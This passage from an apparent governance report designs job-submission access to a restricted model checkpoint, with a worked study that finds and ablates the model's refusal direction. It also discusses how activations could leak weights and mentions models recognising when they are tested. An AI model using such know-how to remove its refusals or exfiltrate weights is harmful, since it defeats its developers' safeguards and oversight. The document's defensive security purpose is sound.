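A secure enclave could protect both the auditor's test and the company's model. It is a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the people who run the machine. The test runs on the model inside the enclave, and only the result comes out. Charnock and colleagues point out that all parties still have to be online at the same time. They also expect that enclaves and similar tools will need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

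### The companies' own staff

Companies have published very little about how their own researchers access model weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe one internal system, Anthropic's Garçon, which dates from 2021 or earlier. Anthropic's researchers used it to inspect and customise large models on a remote cluster. Because they could attach any code to a model, it was unsafe for several people to share one running copy, so each researcher needed a separate copy in memory.

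Garçon was a form of remote execution, but the description of it covers cost and convenience, not whether the system limited what researchers could take out or whether they could also open the checkpoint files directly. No AI company appears to have announced moving its own staff to job submission to protect its weights.

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what a company's employees and outsiders can do with its models may grow, and argues for giving both the same access. Having staff run experiments by submitting jobs could help, because a company that had built a safe system for this could open it to outsiders at little extra cost.

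The system would have to support demanding work from the start. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, 25 of the 32 papers based on an organisation's own models were about alignment or interpretability. Researchers doing this work would need fine-tuning and access to activations through the job system, as NDIF's users have. They would probably look for ways around a system that only let them send the model prompts and read its answers.

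## A worked example of job submission for a restricted checkpoint

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to find the internal direction that the company's secret model uses when it refuses a request. The example is hypothetical, but researchers have done the same experiment on open models. The experiment is a good test of job submission because it needs the model's activations, which customers never see, but produces a result of only about 16 kilobytes.

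### The experiment

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, developed the method on 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests, recorded its activations, and averaged them over each group. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests).

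In a toy model of width two, the average activations might be (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so r is (4, 0). Only the first number is related to refusal. To test whether r controls refusal, the researcher can add r to the activations for a harmless request and see whether the model now refuses. She can also remove the part of the activations that lies along r, which turns (5, 1) into (0, 1), and see whether the model stops refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found that both interventions had these effects in all 13 models they tested. They warned that the finding might not hold for larger proprietary models, which is a good reason to repeat the study on one.

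The secret model in this example has 500 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. At two bytes a weight it takes up 1 terabyte. That is a modest size for 2026, when DeepSeek released an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

The researcher uses 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), half of them harmful. Arditi and colleagues calculated each direction from 128 prompts of each kind, but a larger set lets her compare different reasons for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories, including dangerous requests, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. The categories had clearly different directions, but adding any one of them made the model refuse more prompts of every kind.

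### OpenSAFELY's steps, applied to a model

The study follows the nine steps of OpenSAFELY's workflow.

1. The researcher creates a code repository, so the company can tie every run to an exact version of her program.
2. Instead of a dataset definition, she writes a list of the prompts, layers and token positions she needs.
3. Instead of generating dummy data, she downloads a small open model of similar design.
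4. She writes a program that averages the activations, calculates the direction and tests it.
5. She runs the whole program on the small model.
6. She submits it, and the company runs it on the secret model.
7. She looks at the results inside the secure environment and takes out anything that should stay there.
8. She requests the release of the files she needs outside.
9. She improves the program and repeats the steps as necessary.

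OpenSAFELY limits a dataset to one row per patient. A company could similarly let a program save activations for only one token per prompt, making the files 100 times smaller. This would not harm the study, since *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) calculated refusal directions from the last token of each of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

### What the small model shows and what it misses

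A run on the small model exposes ordinary programming mistakes, such as a misspelt layer name, two lists of different lengths or a results file in the wrong format. The researcher can then send the same code to a remote model by changing one setting in NNsight, the package NDIF's users work with, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show. Similarly, the same command in OpenSAFELY's query language produces dummy data on her computer and the real dataset inside the secure environment.

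Some mistakes cause no error message. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* warns that randomly generated medical codes can have the right format without being real codes, so a program that searches for a particular diagnosis finds nobody. The equivalent mistake here is reading the wrong token. Every chat model adds a few markers after the user's message, and these differ between models. Joad and colleagues read the second-to-last token in a Gemma model and the last one in a Qwen model. A program that always reads the second-to-last token would run on both models but read the wrong token in the Qwen model.

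The best layer and strength also differ between models. Joad and colleagues added the direction at layer 20 in Gemma, 16 in Llama and 14 in Qwen, and multiplied it by 100 in Gemma but by 2.5 in Llama. The researcher should therefore let the program search for these settings on the secret model instead of copying them from the small one. If she is an outsider, she may not know how many layers the model has, but she can specify layers as fractions of its depth, as *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* does.

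The small model may also lack the behaviour she wants to study, or show it to a different degree. The best evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights, but left out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no smooth trend. It trained probes to recognise test prompts from activations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Gemma 2 family, the best score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion weights to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered as the models grew.

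A researcher who developed such a probe on the smallest Gemma would have expected it to work on the largest, where it did little better than guessing. The risk is probably lower for refusal, because the method worked on every model that Arditi and colleagues tried, but none of those was as large as the secret model.

### Running the job on the secret model

Suppose the first job fails to find a useful direction. Adding r raises the share of harmless requests that the model refuses only from 2% to 3%. The researcher can't open the activations to see why. She suspects her program read the wrong layer, so she submits a second job that calculates a direction at five token positions in each of the 80 layers. The job tests all 400 directions on a separate set of prompts, saves the directions inside the secure environment and shows her a table of their scores. The best direction comes from layer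 52, and a third job confirms that it works on new prompts.

She still doesn't know what the direction means. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a direction for recognising that a request is harmful from a direction for refusing it, and reports that adding either one made a Llama 3 model refuse harmless requests. She therefore needs at least one more job to tell them apart. She might finish in eight rounds if all goes well, but that is optimistic, since OpenSAFELY's early projects averaged about 200 job requests.

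She can work at this pace only if she can see results before anyone checks them, as in Airlock. According to the Bennett Institute, if checkers object to a file she wants to take out, she has to explain it, remove it or run a new job with different controls.

Because the checkpoint is frozen, a checker who doubts a result can rerun the program and compare. This is harder with patient records, which change from week to week. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* warns that rerunning a study can produce slightly different counts, which may prevent their release.

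### The outputs and a rule for each

For each output, the table gives the size, the total for 10,000 similar jobs and a rule for handling it. The figures are based on the researcher reading 200 answers of 500 words each.

| Output | One job | 10,000 jobs | Total compared with the weights | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates and test scores | 5 KB | 50 MB | 0.005% | Release |
| The finished direction | 16 KB | 164 MB | 0.016% | Keep inside for later jobs |
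| Sample answers | 600 KB | 6 GB | 0.6% | Review |
| All 400 candidate directions | 6.6 MB | 66 GB | 6.6% | Keep inside for later jobs |
| Activations for the last token | 164 MB | 1.6 TB | 164% | Keep inside for later jobs |
| Activations for every token | 16 GB | 164 TB | 16,400% | Keep inside for later jobs |

The company can release the refusal rates automatically and count them towards a limit. The direction is small enough to release too, but nobody can use it without access to the model's internals, so the researcher loses nothing by leaving it where her later jobs can load it. A person needs to read the sample answers because some come from a model with its refusals removed. They may contain instructions for something dangerous, which would easily fit in 600 kilobytes.

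Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent by editing the weights. A job that saved the edited model would create another 1-terabyte checkpoint, without the original's safeguards. The program can get the same effect by changing the activations as the model runs, so the company has little reason to let a job save an edited copy.

A limit on total size works well for the small outputs. If the company released the refusal rates, the direction and the sample answers from all 10,000 jobs, they would total 6.2 gigabytes, or 0.6% of the size of the weights. By the earlier bit-counting argument, nobody could rebuild the model from that.

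The same limit works badly for raw activations. One job's activations take up 16 gigabytes, so a yearly limit of 10 gigabytes would block them even if the file were harmless. A limit high enough to let the file out would also allow a million directions, so it would hardly restrain anyone. After 61 activation files of this size, the company would have released as many bytes as the model contains.

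Size is also a poor guide to what the activations reveal. Most of the 16 gigabytes may be useless to a thief, but 268 megabytes of matching inputs and outputs could be enough to recover the weights of a step that only multiplies its input by 67 million weights. A size limit would not distinguish those 268 megabytes from 268 megabytes of charts. The company therefore needs a rule based on file type that keeps activations inside, whatever their size.

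OpenSAFELY's own limits would not fit this study. It accepts files of up to 16 megabytes, so someone could split the raw activations into about a thousand files within that limit. It also allows at most 5,000 rows in a table, so it would refuse the harmless 16-kilobyte direction if the researcher saved it with one number per row.

OpenSAFELY's way of labelling files would be more useful. Researchers mark each output as highly or moderately sensitive, and only moderately sensitive ones reach the viewing area. According to OpenSAFELY's *Warn about invalid moderately_sensitive outputs* (2023), the system withholds a file labelled moderately sensitive if it is too large or has a column of patient identifiers. A company could similarly withhold any file with a separate row of activations for each prompt. OpenSAFELY designed its check to catch accidents. A hostile author could hide protected material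 in an ordinary-looking result, so the limit on total size has to cover files that pass every other check.

Finished results aren't always small. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of tools that break activations down into features people can interpret. The tools have more than 1 trillion weights, while the largest model they were built for has 27 billion. At two bytes a weight, the tools take up at least 2 terabytes and the model 54 gigabytes. Google DeepMind could publish the tools because the models were already open. A company that built similar tools for a secret model would have to keep them inside its secure environment and let researchers use them by submitting jobs.

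### The Five Safes applied to the study

Each part of the Five Safes needs a new test when the protected material is a checkpoint.

| Part | Usual test for patient records | New test for a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is the purpose lawful and in the public interest? | Could the findings help someone remove the model's safeguards? |
| People | Has the researcher completed training and signed an agreement? | Who, or what, wrote the code? |
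| Settings | Can the researcher reach the records directly? | Does everything that leaves pass through a limit the researcher's code can't change? |
| Data | How much identifying detail remains? | Would an open model, or an older one, answer the question? |
| Outputs | Could a result identify a patient? | How much has left in total, and does the file reveal the model's design? |

**Projects.** The study could help people weaken the model, because a refusal direction can also be used to switch refusals off. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this costs less than $5 in computing for an open model with 70 billion weights. Keeping the direction secret gives little protection against someone who has stolen the weights, since they could calculate it themselves. The greater risk is that staff could use the job system to get harmful answers from the model. The company should approve jobs that remove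 refusals separately from jobs that only measure them.

**People.** Training and contracts offer less protection when an AI system may have written the program. The company can require the researcher to explain what each output is for, but it shouldn't assume she has noticed everything the program does.

The limit on outgoing data works only if normal traffic is small. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's security systems can block traffic when unusually heavy network use suggests that someone is taking weights. If a company stored activations outside the protected area, ten thousand jobs would send out 164 terabytes of legitimate data, and a stolen copy of the model would add only 0.6% to that. Activations therefore have to be stored inside the same boundary as the weights. Anthropic also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data left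 its systems, which helped it detect and respond to threats.

**Data.** A hospital can remove names from its records, but a company can't remove the valuable part of a model and still run the study. The company can instead ask whether the study needs this model. The researcher could test most of her ideas about refusal on open models and use the restricted checkpoint only to check whether they hold at a larger scale.

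**Outputs.** Anyone who opens the file containing the direction can count its 8,192 numbers and learn the model's width. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish this kind of detail. Staff who already know the width learn nothing new from the file, but this is a good reason not to send it to an outside evaluator. The 80 rows in the table of 400 scores also reveal the number of layers.

### Fine-tuning with frequent inspection

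Next, the researcher trains the secret model further so that it refuses fewer harmless requests without helping with more harmful ones. Training runs for 5,000 steps. Every 100 steps, or 50 times in all, she wants to check the refusal rates, read some answers and decide whether to continue, change a setting or go back.

The secure environment can hold all 50 complete saved states. Each takes up 6 terabytes, including the running averages, for a total of 300 terabytes. Keeping them there spares the company the slow checks that health bodies make before releasing a trained model. *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE*, from the Scottish health data service HIC, says that approval takes one to three days for simple files and may take significantly longer for AI models.

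The difficulty for the researcher is the total time she spends waiting, which the table shows as the number of times she needs to see a result multiplied by the time each result takes to reach her. The first column of times assumes an automatic system as fast as LISSY, the second assumes a person who clears each result in one working day, and the third uses OpenSAFELY's target for checking releases.

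| Work | Results she needs to see | Two minutes each | One working day each | Five working days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal study, if all goes well | 8 | 16 minutes | 8 days | 8 weeks |
| Fine-tuning, 50 planned inspections | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 weeks | 1 year |
| Fine-tuning, with 20 further questions at each inspection | 1,000 | 33 hours | 4 years | 20 years |

Even the planned inspections would be impractical if a person had to check every result, but they would fit easily into a working day if results appeared automatically in a viewing area. The researcher can also reduce the number of inspections by writing her decisions into the program. For example, the program could stop if the model helps with more than 5% of harmful requests, or try six settings in one job and return a single table.

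This works for problems she can foresee. Suppose that after 2,000 steps the refusal rates look excellent, but the model has started to answer every medical question with the same paragraph. No rule in the program checks for that, and she notices it only by reading the answers. She then wants to ask the half-trained model another question, change a word and ask again. Each question depends on the last answer, so she can't put them all in one job. At two minutes each, 1,000 questions would keep her waiting for most of a working week, so she would probably ask fewer and miss things.

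Job submission stops being practical at this point, even if it is fully automated. The researcher needs a live session with the half-trained model, in an isolated room or on a remote desktop that limits what her programs can display. The session is expensive because the model occupies at least a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, and other researchers can't share a copy whose weights keep changing. If she reads for 20 minutes at each of the 50 inspections, those chips sit idle for nearly 17 hours.

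She can go back to submitting jobs once she knows what she is looking for, as IAB's remote desktop users do with their final programs. She would write a test for the repeated paragraph, run it as a job on all 50 saved states and request the release of a 50-row table.
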